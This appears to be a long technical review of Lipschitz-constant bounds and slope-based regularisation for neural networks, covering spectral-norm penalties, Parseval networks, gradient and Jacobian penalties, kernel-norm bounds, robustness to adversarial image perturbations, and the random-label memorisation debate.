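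Finding the largest slope is hard when the units' vectors oppose one another. With three units contributing $(3,0)$, $(-2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, activating all three gives a slope of 3.6, but activating only the first and third gives 4.5. A layer of 100 units has about $10^{30}$ subsets, and the proof shows that no efficient algorithm exists for the general problem unless P = NP.

Practical methods therefore bound the constant from above or below. The slope at any sampled input is a lower bound. The product of spectral norms is an upper bound, which Scaman and Virmaux tighten with a method called SeqLip. It takes each pair of neighbouring layers together and calculates the most that the activations between them could let through. For the two-unit network, SeqLip gives exactly 3 rather than the true value of 2, because it allows the second unit to be active while the first is off, which no input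 can achieve.

Their measurements suggest that the product gets worse quickly with depth:

| Trained network | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Best lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, two inputs | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 10 layers, two inputs | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| 4 convolutional layers, MNIST | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| 10 convolutional layers, MNIST | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 108 |
| AlexNet, an early large image classifier | 36,200,000 | 5,450,000 | none given |

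The rows with two inputs are the most informative, because a grid search over the plane comes close to the true constant. The ten-layer product in those rows is about 1,100 times too large. On MNIST the lower estimate comes from simulated annealing, a random search that fell well short of the grid search on the smaller problems, so part of that gap may be due to the search. The SeqLip figures for large layers are not strict guarantees, because they come from a greedy search for a maximum, and those for AlexNet also use only the 200 largest singular values of each layer.

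Misalignment between layers explains at least some of this growth. Scaman and Virmaux show that if each matrix has one dominant direction, and these directions are random and independent, then each activation layer reduces the slope by a factor of about $\pi$ that the product does not include. Five linear layers have four activation layers between them, so the total reduction is a factor of nearly 100.

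Luo and colleagues review several other families of estimators, which trade tightness against computation. Extreme-value methods sample many gradients and extrapolate from the largest to a likely maximum. They scale to large networks but give no guarantees. Convex relaxations replace each activation with looser constraints that an efficient solver can handle. They give true upper bounds that are usually tighter than the product, but the computation required rises steeply with the size of the network. Integer programming uses a variable to represent whether each ReLU unit is on or off. It can find the exact constant if it runs to completion, which may take exponential time.

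Luo and colleagues also correct some constants from earlier papers. The steepest slope of the sigmoid activation is $\tfrac14$, but Scaman and Virmaux had put it at 1. The larger value still gives a valid bound, but over nine sigmoid layers it makes the product about 260,000 ($4^9$) times larger than necessary.

### Keeping the norms small during training

The penalty or constraint is evaluated many thousands of times during training, so a bound that is quick to compute matters more than a tight one. The main methods all work layer by layer on the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix. The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions. Weight decay penalises the sum of their squares.

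Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, penalise only the largest one. They add

$$\frac\lambda2\sum_{k=1}^K\|W_k\|_2^2$$

to the loss and estimate each norm by power iteration. This starts from a random vector $v$ and repeatedly replaces it with $W^\top Wv$, rescaled to length 1. Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along every singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the largest soon dominates. The length of $Wv$ is then the estimate.

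For a matrix with singular values 3 and 0.5, starting midway between the two directions, the first estimate of the largest singular value is 2.15 and the second is 2.999. The weights change little between training steps, so the method starts each step from the previous $v$, and Yoshida and Miyato found one round per step sufficient. If $v$ and $u$ are the unit vectors for the largest singular value $\sigma$, with $Wv=\sigma u$, the gradient of the penalty is $\lambda\sigma uv^\top$. A training step with this gradient reduces the 3 and leaves the 0.5 unchanged, whereas weight decay would reduce both in the same proportion.

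The penalty adds up the squared norms, while the Lipschitz bound multiplies the norms, but a small sum still forces a small product. If the squared norms of $K$ layers add up to $S$, the product of the norms is at most $(S/K)^{K/2}$, by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, count the use of a sum against the penalty, which is a weak objection given this limit.

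Cisse and colleagues instead push all the singular values towards 1. After each ordinary training step, they update every hidden layer's matrix by

$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta WW^\top W,$$

which changes each singular value $s$ to $(1+\beta)s-\beta s^3$. With $\beta=0.01$ one update takes 3 to 2.76 and 0.5 to 0.504. (On CIFAR they used 0.0003, so the correction is gradual.) Their networks also treat residual connections differently. A residual block normally adds its input to its output, which can double the slope, and twelve such blocks could multiply it by 4,096. Parseval networks take a weighted average of the two, with weights that sum to 1, so the block's slope stays at most 1 if the layers inside it obey the same limit. Ordinary weight decay on the last layer controls the remaining scale.

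Gouk and colleagues set a hard limit. After each training step they compute the norm of each matrix and, if it exceeds $\lambda$, divide the whole matrix by the excess:

$$W\leftarrow\frac{W}{\max(1,\ \|W\|/\lambda)}.$$

With $\lambda=2$ this turns singular values of 3 and 0.5 into 2 and 0.33. They call it a projection to the nearest allowed matrix, which is true when distance is measured in the same norm. But lowering the 3 to 2 and leaving the 0.5 alone would be equally near and would change less of the layer. Their method also works with the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, which can be computed without iteration because they are the largest column sum and the largest row sum of absolute weights.

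### What the methods actually limit

In image networks most layers are convolutional. They slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and reuse it at every position. Yoshida and Miyato flatten these filters into a matrix and penalise its spectral norm, which is not the spectral norm of the layer. A single 3-by-3 filter with all nine weights equal to $\tfrac19$ flattens to a row of length $\tfrac13$. But the filter maps a constant image to itself (away from the edges), so the layer's true norm is 1. Over ten such layers, the product of the flattened matrices' norms would be too small by a factor of $3^{10}$, or 59,049.

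Cisse and colleagues allow for the overlap by dividing the layer's output by the square root of the filter's size. Gouk and colleagues run power iteration on the convolution itself, passing a vector forwards and then backwards through the layer. The estimated norm is always too low if the iteration stops before it converges. When Gouk and colleagues checked a trained network with enough rounds to converge, some layers exceeded the limit of 4.

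A limit of 4 per layer is also a very weak constraint on the whole network. Over nineteen layers it permits a Lipschitz bound of $4^{19}$, about 275 billion. A margin of 10 would then certify a radius of only $3\times10^{-11}$, so the certificate can't explain any benefit the constraint has in practice.

Batch normalisation creates another loophole because it rescales each channel, so halving all the weights of the preceding convolution leaves the function unchanged. The normalising step's own slope belongs in the product, and Gouk and colleagues constrain it along with the weights. Yoshida and Miyato penalise only the weight matrices, although the DenseNets in two of their four experiments normally contain batch normalisation. With batch normalisation, their penalty can still reduce the relative differences between singular values, but it can't control the overall slope.

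### Gains in accuracy

Yoshida and Miyato trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10, a network-in-network model and a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes), and another DenseNet on STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images. They compared their penalty with weight decay, a simple form of adversarial training, and no regulariser.

With batches of 64, the results were mixed. The spectral penalty was best on CIFAR-10, with 90.4% accuracy against 89.8% for no regulariser, and on STL-10, with 73.5% against 72.4%. Weight decay was best in both CIFAR-100 settings, by 0.3 and 0.9 points. With batches of 4,096, which usually lower test accuracy, the spectral penalty was best in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Each regulariser kept the same strength throughout, so some of the large-batch advantage could arise because the chosen strength of weight decay suited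 small batches better.

Yoshida and Miyato's claim about the generalisation gap, which they measure as the difference between training and test accuracy, also needs correcting. They write that their penalty gave the smallest gap everywhere except on STL-10, but in their results for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with batches of 64, the gap is 9.5 points for the spectral penalty and 8.0 for weight decay.

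Gouk and colleagues ran a broader comparison and found that their constraint did little by itself. With the spectral norm, it raised a VGG network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.4% to 89.0%, a smaller gain than dropout or batch normalisation gave. The gains were large when the constraint was added to batch normalisation, raising accuracy from 90.5% to 93.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.2% to 70.2% on CIFAR-100. On wide residual networks, which already used batch normalisation, the gains were only 0.3 and 0.7 points. On the Street View House Numbers (SVHN), photographs of digits, the spectral version slightly reduced the accuracy of both architectures.

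They also tested Yoshida and Miyato's penalty, which did worse than their own spectral constraint in nearly every comparison and made the VGG network less accurate on CIFAR-10 than it was without regularisation. On ten tabular datasets, batch normalisation with the $\ell_\infty$ constraint had the highest mean accuracy on seven, but its overall advantage over batch normalisation alone was not statistically significant. In the abstract of the journal version, also titled *Regularisation of neural networks by enforcing Lipschitz continuity* (2020), they make the stronger claim that the constrained models outperform those trained with other common regularisers, especially when training data are scarce.

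Neither comparison reports how much the image results vary between training runs. At 90% accuracy, testing on 10,000 images gives a standard error of 0.3 points even without that variation, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The six-point gain on CIFAR-100 is too large to be noise, but it does not show that a lower Lipschitz constant caused the improvement. Generalisation bounds that contain the product of spectral norms give a reason to expect such an effect, but a valid bound can be too loose to explain the result.

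### Accuracy under attack

Among these early papers, only the one on Parseval networks measured accuracy on adversarial inputs. Cisse and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step that changes every pixel by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss. They report attack strength as a signal-to-noise ratio. At 40 decibels the perturbation is 1% as long as the image vector, and at 33 decibels it is about 2.2%. The percentages below are for wide residual networks.

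| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | 40 dB | 33 dB | CIFAR-100, clean | 40 dB | 33 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 76.6 | 67.2 | 79.7 | 44.6 | 34.5 |
| Parseval | 96.3 | 81.8 | 69.1 | 80.7 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| Ordinary, adversarial | 95.5 | 86.8 | 84.9 | 79.2 | 56.7 | 51.8 |
| Parseval, adversarial | 96.1 | 86.9 | 84.5 | 80.2 | 58.9 | 39.6 |

Parseval training improved accuracy under attack, by almost 11 points on CIFAR-100 at 40 decibels. It did not lower accuracy on clean images except on SVHN, where Parseval networks scored 98.1% and the ordinary network 98.4%, although the paper claims an improvement on every dataset. Against the stronger attack, adversarial training did much better than Parseval training, and adding the Parseval constraint to adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 12 points.

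These figures probably overstate the robustness of all four kinds of network, because a one-step attack is weaker than PGD, which takes repeated steps. They may especially overstate it for the adversarially trained networks, which were trained on examples from the same type of attack. Cisse and colleagues also did not report margins or certified radii, so we can't tell from their results whether the constraint improved the ratio of margin to slope or made the one-step attack less effective for some other reason.

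### Every input or a sample of them

Unlike any sampled function norm, the product bound applies to unseen inputs, including those an adversary chooses. It also requires no unlabelled images or choice of $Q$.

The two approaches penalise different features of a function. Gouk and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 points from

$$\sin(x)+\tfrac15\cos(19x),$$

a slow wave with a small, fast ripple on top. The ripple accounts for only about 4% of the average squared output, so a function norm hardly registers it. But its steepest slope is 3.8, compared with 1 for the slow wave. For suitable values of $\lambda$, the constrained networks fitted the slow wave and ignored the ripple, which is the desired behaviour if the ripple is noise.

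With $\lambda=1$ the networks failed to fit even the slow wave. This puzzled Gouk and colleagues, since the sine function's slope never exceeds 1, and they suspected the optimiser. However, no network under this constraint can have slopes of both 1 and $-1$. If every layer's norm is at most 1, the slope can have magnitude 1 only where every unit that carries any weight is active. Wherever that happens, the network computes the same linear function, so the slope has the same sign. The constraint therefore excludes some functions that satisfy the Lipschitz limit it was meant to enforce.

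Much of this drawback comes from making each layer allow for a worst case that real data may never produce. *MaxGain* (2018) replaces each layer's norm with its "gain", which measures how much the layer stretches the activations it receives from actual examples. This assumes that natural inputs occupy a small part of the input space, and that stretching elsewhere doesn't affect ordinary accuracy. The method gives up the guarantee, because an adversary can choose inputs outside that part of the space.

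## The case for penalising the slope at sampled inputs

A gradient penalty acts on the slope of the whole network at sampled inputs, usually the training examples. It avoids the looseness of the product bound but doesn't directly limit the slope at other inputs. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced the idea in 1991 as double backpropagation, aiming to narrow the generalisation gap. Later researchers used it as a defence against adversarial examples.

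### Differentiating twice

Drucker and LeCun added the squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

Backpropagation computes the loss's derivatives by working backwards through the network, and continuing to the input gives $\nabla_x\ell$ with little extra computation. Training also needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights, which involves second derivatives of the loss. To compute it, software records the operations of the first backward pass and then runs a second backward pass through them. As *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains, this avoids building the full matrix of second derivatives.

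### An approximation to worst-case training

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss changes by approximately $\nabla_x\ell\cdot\delta$. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ does best by moving along the gradient, which raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2$. If the attacker may instead change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, the best move is the fast gradient sign step, with the full amount spent on every pixel. This gives

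$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\approx\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|_1,$$

where the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The left-hand side is the inner maximum in adversarial training, so a gradient penalty approximates adversarial training without searching for attacks.

The two-unit network from the first section shows that the approximation is reliable only if the slope stays nearly constant over the whole range of allowed perturbations. With the two-class loss $\log(1+e^{-f(x)})$, the estimate of the worst loss at $x=1.5$ with $\varepsilon=0.25$ is 0.247, and the true value is 0.252. At $x=1.1$ with $\varepsilon=0.6$, the estimate is 0.217 and the true value is 0.313. The gradient at 1.1 also points right, but the worst input within reach is to the left, on the far side of the bend at $x=1$.

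### The slope of the loss and the slope of the logits

The loss gradient depends on the network's confidence as well as its slope. Cross-entropy is almost flat for a confident, correct prediction, so its gradient there is close to zero even when the logits are steep. Multiplying the two-unit network's output by 10 leaves the decision boundary unchanged and raises the slope at $x=1.5$ from 1 to 10, but lowers the loss gradient from 0.18 to 0.000003. A network can therefore lower a penalty on the loss gradient by becoming more confident. This is one way to get gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples exist.

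*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) penalises the slope of the logits instead. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input coordinate, and the penalty is the sum of its squared entries, $\|J(x)\|_F^2$. For a linear classifier, this is ordinary weight decay. Confident predictions no longer reduce the penalty. Shrinking all the logits would reduce it without moving the decision boundary, but the cross-entropy term counteracts this because it falls as margins grow.

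*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) compared penalising the Jacobian of the logits with penalising the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities on 2,000 MNIST digits. Penalising the logits' Jacobian worked slightly better. A likely reason is that the softmax shrinks the slope. Luo and colleagues show that its Lipschitz constant is only $\tfrac12$, and it flattens out when the network is confident.

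Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, which is prohibitive for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Hoffman and colleagues estimate its size from a random direction $v$ of length 1 in the space of logits:

$$\|J(x)\|_F^2=C\ \mathbb{E}_v\,\|v^\top J(x)\|_2^2.$$

Suppose there are two classes and the Jacobian is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, so its squared norm is 10. Estimating the squared norm from a single random direction gives a value between 2 and 18, but the average over random directions is exactly 10. Much of the error cancels over a batch of 100 examples. On MNIST, training with one random direction per example produced networks almost identical to those trained with the exact penalty. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and up to twice as long on CIFAR-10.

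Some researchers penalise the Jacobian of each layer separately. *DREG* (2026) argues for this because individual layers can amplify their inputs even when the network's overall slope is moderate, and reports that its layer-wise penalty consistently beat an input-gradient penalty. Hoffman and colleagues consider the layer-wise version an unnecessarily strong constraint. They have the better argument about sensitivity, because amplification that a later layer cancels does not affect the output. The layer-wise penalty could still help training for other reasons.

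A penalty at sampled inputs can make the function steeper elsewhere. In the two-unit network, one gradient step of size 0.01 on the squared slope at $x=1.5$ alone changes the weights into the hidden units from 1 and 1 to 1.04 and 0.94, and the outgoing weights from 2 and $-3$ to 2.02 and $-2.98$. The slope at 1.5 flattens from $-1$ to $-0.70$, but the slope between 0 and 1 grows from 2 to 2.10, which raises the Lipschitz constant. Samples in both regions would have prevented this, but in thousands of dimensions most regions contain no sample.

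### A thirtyfold smaller slope on MNIST

Hoffman and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and measured the Jacobian norm on test images. Their penalty reduced the norm from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy went from 98.9% to 99.0%. With 30 training examples per class, accuracy was 90.4% without regularisation, 91.3% with the Jacobian penalty and 91.2% with weight decay. No single regulariser had a statistically significant effect on ordinary test accuracy, but combining weight decay, dropout and the Jacobian penalty helped when examples were scarce.

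They also tested the networks on digits from another dataset, USPS. The Jacobian penalty raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.3%, but weight decay reached 83.3%, even though the networks trained with it had a Jacobian norm about four times larger on MNIST. On this evidence, a smaller slope at the data does not by itself improve generalisation.

The Jacobian penalty did much better on perturbed inputs. It gave the best accuracy of any single regulariser under random noise, and it beat adversarial training under PGD and under a stronger attack that searches for the nearest misclassified input. However, adversarial training was a weak baseline here, because it used a single-step attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the PGD test allowed changes of up to 0.125.

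### Other budgets for the attacker

Adversarial training lets the attacker move each input by up to the same distance. Wasserstein robust optimisation instead lets the attacker change the whole data distribution, but limits the average distance moved. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. Training minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution $\hat P$.

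Write $h$ for the loss as a function of the input, with labels held fixed, and $L$ for its Lipschitz constant. Moving some probability a distance $r$ raises the loss there by at most $Lr$. The average distance is at most $\varepsilon$, so

$$\sup_{W(P,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_P[h]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[h]+\varepsilon L.$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary training loss plus a Lipschitz penalty. The two sides are equal if, starting from some training input, the loss can rise at an average rate arbitrarily close to $L$ over arbitrarily long distances. In that case, the attacker moves a tiny fraction of the probability very far. Logistic regression on an unbounded input space meets this condition, so for that model Wasserstein robustness is exactly a penalty on the length of the weight vector.

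Deep networks need not meet this condition. Let the loss be $-f(x)$ for the two-unit network, with a single training input at 1.5. The Lipschitz constant is 2, but moving the input from 1.5 raises the loss by at most 1 per unit of distance, so the attacker gains only $\varepsilon$ while the penalty is $2\varepsilon$. Images add another obstacle because pixel values have a limited range, so inputs cannot move arbitrarily far. For networks, the Lipschitz penalty is therefore in general only an upper bound on the Wasserstein problem.

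The choice of budget determines how much the steepest examples count. Suppose the loss gradient has length 1 at one training input and 7 at another, and $\varepsilon$ is small.

| Limit on the attacker | Approximate rise in average loss | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $\varepsilon$ at every input | $\varepsilon$ times the mean gradient length | $4\varepsilon$ |
| Root-mean-square distance $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ times the root-mean-square length | $5\varepsilon$ |
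| Mean distance $\varepsilon$ (Wasserstein) | at least $\varepsilon$ times the largest length, at most $\varepsilon L$ | at least $7\varepsilon$ |

Double backpropagation penalises the mean squared length, which is the square of the quantity in the middle row.

### A function norm that bounds the slope

Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, connect these penalties to a function norm, but not to the weighted L2 norm. They use an RKHS norm, the kind that kernel methods penalise. A kernel method maps each input $x$ to a point $\Phi(x)$ in a space $\mathcal H$, possibly of infinite dimension, in which the function becomes linear: $f(x)=\langle f,\Phi(x)\rangle_{\mathcal H}$. The slope bound follows in two steps:

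$$|f(x)-f(x')|=\big|\langle f,\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\rangle_{\mathcal H}\big|\le\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\,\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|_{\mathcal H}\le\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\,\|x-x'\|_2.$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because their kernel's mapping never increases the distance between two inputs. The RKHS norm is therefore at least as large as the Lipschitz constant. The weighted L2 norm has no such lower bound. The narrow tents for which the function-norm generalisation bound failed had an L2 norm close to zero but slopes of ten billion, so any norm that satisfies this inequality would penalise them heavily.

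The construction applies to convolutional networks that have no biases and use a smooth approximation to ReLU. Bietti and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU networks may give different predictions from these smooth versions, and only hope that the resulting regularisers will work on ReLU networks. They also apply the regularisers to residual networks, which the construction doesn't cover.

For a binary classifier with labels $y=\pm1$, they prove a bound on the probability that an attacker with $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$ can cause an error on new data. With high probability, for every $f$ in the space and every $\gamma>0$, it is at most

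$$\frac1n\,\#\big\{i:\ y_if(x_i)<\gamma+2\varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\big\}+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\,\bar B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $\bar B$ is the root-mean-square length of the mapped training inputs and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The first term counts training examples whose margins are too small relative to the norm, and the second shrinks with more data. Because the bound holds for all functions at once, it remains valid after training has chosen one, which the 2018 argument for the L2 norm failed to ensure.

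The difficulty is that nobody can compute $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$ for these networks. Bietti and colleagues approximate it from both sides. The norm equals the largest value of $\langle f,u\rangle_{\mathcal H}$ over all $u$ of length at most 1, so restricting $u$ to a smaller set gives a lower bound. Two choices yield familiar penalties:

- Taking $u=\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)$ with $\|\delta\|_2\le1$ gives the largest change in output that a perturbation of length 1 can cause. They call this the adversarial perturbation penalty. Unlike adversarial training it needs no labels, because it attacks the output and not the loss.
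- Taking $u=(\Phi(x)-\Phi(x'))/\|x-x'\|_2$ gives the Lipschitz constant, and hence the largest gradient norm at any input.

In practice they search only the current batch for the largest value, which lowers the bound further. For several classes they add up the squared penalties of the separate logits. The upper bound is an increasing function of the spectral norms of the layers' filters. Altogether,

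$$\max_{x\in\text{batch}}\|\nabla f(x)\|_2\ \le\ \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \le\ \|f\|_{\mathcal H}\ \le\ \omega\big(\|W_1\|,\dots,\|W_K\|\big).$$

The argument for penalising both the upper bound on the norm and the slope at sampled inputs is that they have different strengths. Keeping the upper bound small guarantees a small norm, but the bound may be loose. Penalising the slope at sampled inputs reduces only a lower bound, so it doesn't guarantee a small norm, but it acts on slopes that occur at real data.

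### Accuracy with few examples

Bietti and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with and without data augmentation (random crops and flips). They left out batch normalisation because it would interfere with the spectral norms. They also tested binary classification of protein sequences, with 100 training sequences per task. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for CIFAR-10 and a ranking score (higher is better) for the proteins.

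| Regulariser | VGG, augmented | VGG, plain | ResNet, augmented | ResNet, plain | Proteins, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 51.3 | 44.0 | 44.9 | 37.1 | 0.432 |
| Spectral limit | 54.1 | 46.7 | 47.1 | 37.3 | 0.583 |
| Adversarial training | 51.3 | 44.4 | 45.8 | 41.9 | 0.488 |
| Loss gradient | 55.2 | 43.9 | 49.3 | 44.7 | 0.551 |
| Logit gradient | 54.8 | 46.4 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 0.566 |
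| Adversarial perturbation | 51.4 | 45.1 | 48.7 | 43.7 | 0.577 |
| Logit gradient and spectral limit | 55.2 | 46.8 | 49.1 | 44.9 | 0.576 |
| Adversarial perturbation and spectral limit | 54.0 | 46.7 | 48.1 | 43.6 | 0.631 |

The logit-gradient penalty has the most consistent advantage. Bietti and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparisons on ten new random subsets, using both networks, 1,000 or 5,000 images, and training with or without augmentation. The penalty beat weight decay significantly in all eight settings. Because of the repetition, this evidence is stronger than that in the early papers on spectral norms.

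On 300 MNIST digits, accuracy was 94.1% with the logit-gradient penalty and 89.3% with weight decay. Combining the adversarial perturbation penalty with a penalty on the response to small deformations of the digits raised accuracy to 95.2%.

Bietti and colleagues chose the penalty strengths on 10,000 labelled images, ten times as many as they trained on, which could have inflated the advantage over weight decay. With only 1,000 images for tuning, the advantage on the augmented VGG network was still 3.6 points.

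The case for combining both kinds of bound is weaker than the paper suggests. Adding the spectral limit to a gradient penalty significantly improved results in only 6 of 16 comparisons. With 5,000 augmented images, adding it to the logit-gradient penalty lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on both networks. The combination did best on the protein tasks, but some of their test sequences also appear in the tasks used for tuning.

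### Accuracy under attack

The robustness experiments used VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 at many penalty strengths, and compared accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with ordinary accuracy. Limiting the spectral norms alone did not produce robust networks. Combining the limit with adversarial training did better, and helped most against large perturbations. Loss-gradient penalties gave the best trade-off between the two accuracies when regularisation was weak. Adversarial training overtook them with stronger regularisation, as expected when perturbations are too large for the first-order approximation to hold.

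As adversarial training became stronger, the measured effect of perturbations near the data fell, but the product of the spectral norms, at the other end of the chain of bounds, rose. The two stayed closer together with the gradient and adversarial perturbation penalties. Adversarially trained networks can therefore resist attacks near the data while their global bound gets worse, so this kind of robustness doesn't require a small product of spectral norms.

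### ImageNet and smooth activations

Until recently gradient penalties had a poor record on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, revisited them on ImageNet with a Swin transformer, a more modern image network. Their objective is almost exactly the first-order approximation for $\ell_\infty$ attacks:

$$0.8\,\ell+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|_1,$$

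with $\varepsilon=4/255$ and $\sigma=0.225$, the factor by which the network's preprocessing rescales pixel values. Relative to the loss, the penalty has 1.5 times the weight that the approximation implies.

They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks with no parameters to tune. One of these attacks uses no gradients. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still treats AutoAttack as a standard test. The comparison in the last row is with adversarial training using a three-step attack.

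| Training | Clean | $\varepsilon=1/255$ | $\varepsilon=2/255$ | $\varepsilon=4/255$ | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 | 2.94 |

Training with the gradient penalty, without any attacked images, came within 4.5 points of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Increasing the penalty's weight reduced the gap to 3.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. On CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon=8/255$, the penalty gave 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.7% on clean images, compared with 42.1% and 69.8% for adversarial training. Several checks suggest that gradient masking does not explain the penalised network's robustness. For example, attacks built on the adversarially trained network were less effective against the penalised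 network than attacks built on the penalised network itself.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the success to smooth activations. They replaced the ReLU units in a ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, which are similar curves without the sharp corner, and trained every version with the same recipe.

| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
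|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| GELU | 60.3 | 30.0 | 59.3 | 32.6 |
| SiLU | 61.8 | 30.6 | 60.6 | 33.4 |

Their explanation is that a ReLU network's gradient jumps at each corner, so gradient descent on the penalty loses its usual justification. In the two-unit network, the bias of the second unit determines where the function bends, but moving the bend from 1 to 1.01 leaves the slope at $x=1.5$ unchanged. A penalty on the output's slope therefore gives the biases of a ReLU network no training signal, as *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* also notes. The loss gradient does depend on the biases, but only through the network's confidence. Neither penalty registers a nearby bend, such as the one that made the first-order estimate fail at $x=1.1$. With a smooth activation the slope changes gradually, so the slope at an input gives some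 information about nearby slopes.

Gradient penalties may still help ReLU networks despite this result. Hoffman et al. and Bietti et al. both obtained gains on smaller problems, with different penalties and strengths. The ReLU network on ImageNet started from a pretrained model, and its clean accuracy fell sharply under the penalty, to 16.9%, so a weaker penalty might have done better. Even with smooth activations, training collapsed without an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate, so poor optimisation may explain some of the earlier failures.

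The gradient's direction may matter as well as its size. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the logits' gradients to line up with the edges in each image, without penalising their length. Accuracy under AutoAttack reached 35.0%, compared with zero for ordinary training. However, this penalty may also shorten the gradients indirectly.

The remaining gap to adversarial training seems to come from how the loss behaves between samples. On clean images, the loss gradient had the same average length, 0.31, in the penalised and the adversarially trained networks. Along the path of an attack, the gradient and the curvature rose faster in the penalised network. Applying the penalty to images with added Gaussian noise raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 51.7% to 52.0%. Applying it to attacked images gave 56.5%, but that network started from the adversarially trained one,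 which had already reached 56.1%.

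## The case that norm and slope control are the wrong tools

The methods described so far are all based on the assumption that a network improves when training limits the size or slope of its function. Luo and colleagues even call Lipschitz continuity a fundamental principle for building trustworthy networks. Sceptics reply that networks generalise without explicit penalties, and that the usual slope limits exclude some very simple functions. They also argue that fitting data smoothly requires far larger networks than merely fitting it, and that robustness may reduce accuracy whatever method produces it.

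### Networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after replacing every label with a random class. They kept the architectures, the optimiser and its settings unchanged, but switched off explicit regularisation. The images no longer carried any information about the labels, but the networks still reached almost 100% training accuracy. Their test accuracy was about 10%, which is chance.

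The table compares this with training on the true labels (all figures are percentages).

| Network | Test accuracy, crops and weight decay | Weight decay only | Neither | Training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 89.1 | 86.0 | 85.8 | 100.0 |
| Small AlexNet | 81.2 | 77.4 | 76.1 | 99.8 |
| Three hidden layers, fully connected | not tested | 53.4 | 52.4 | 100.0 |
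| One hidden layer, fully connected | not tested | 50.4 | 50.5 | 99.3 |

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment undermines the classical argument that networks have a small generalisation gap because they can represent only a limited set of functions. With random labels the test error must be high, so a small gap would require high training error too, but the training error was close to zero. The networks can therefore represent functions that memorise the whole training set, yet the same networks do well on new images when trained with true labels.

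Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. The unregularised networks lost only a few points of accuracy, and regularised networks could still memorise random labels. On ImageNet, an Inception network with dropout and weight decay fitted 91% of about 1.3 million random labels.

This is a problem for the stability argument that Rannen Triki and colleagues gave for the function norm. Uniform stability requires a training method to be stable on every possible dataset, including one with random labels. A method that memorises random labels has a large generalisation gap on that dataset, so its $\beta$ must be large, which makes the bound useless for the true labels too. A small function norm doesn't prevent memorisation either. The narrow tents from the earlier counterexample could fit random labels as easily as correct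 ones, with the same tiny L2 norm.

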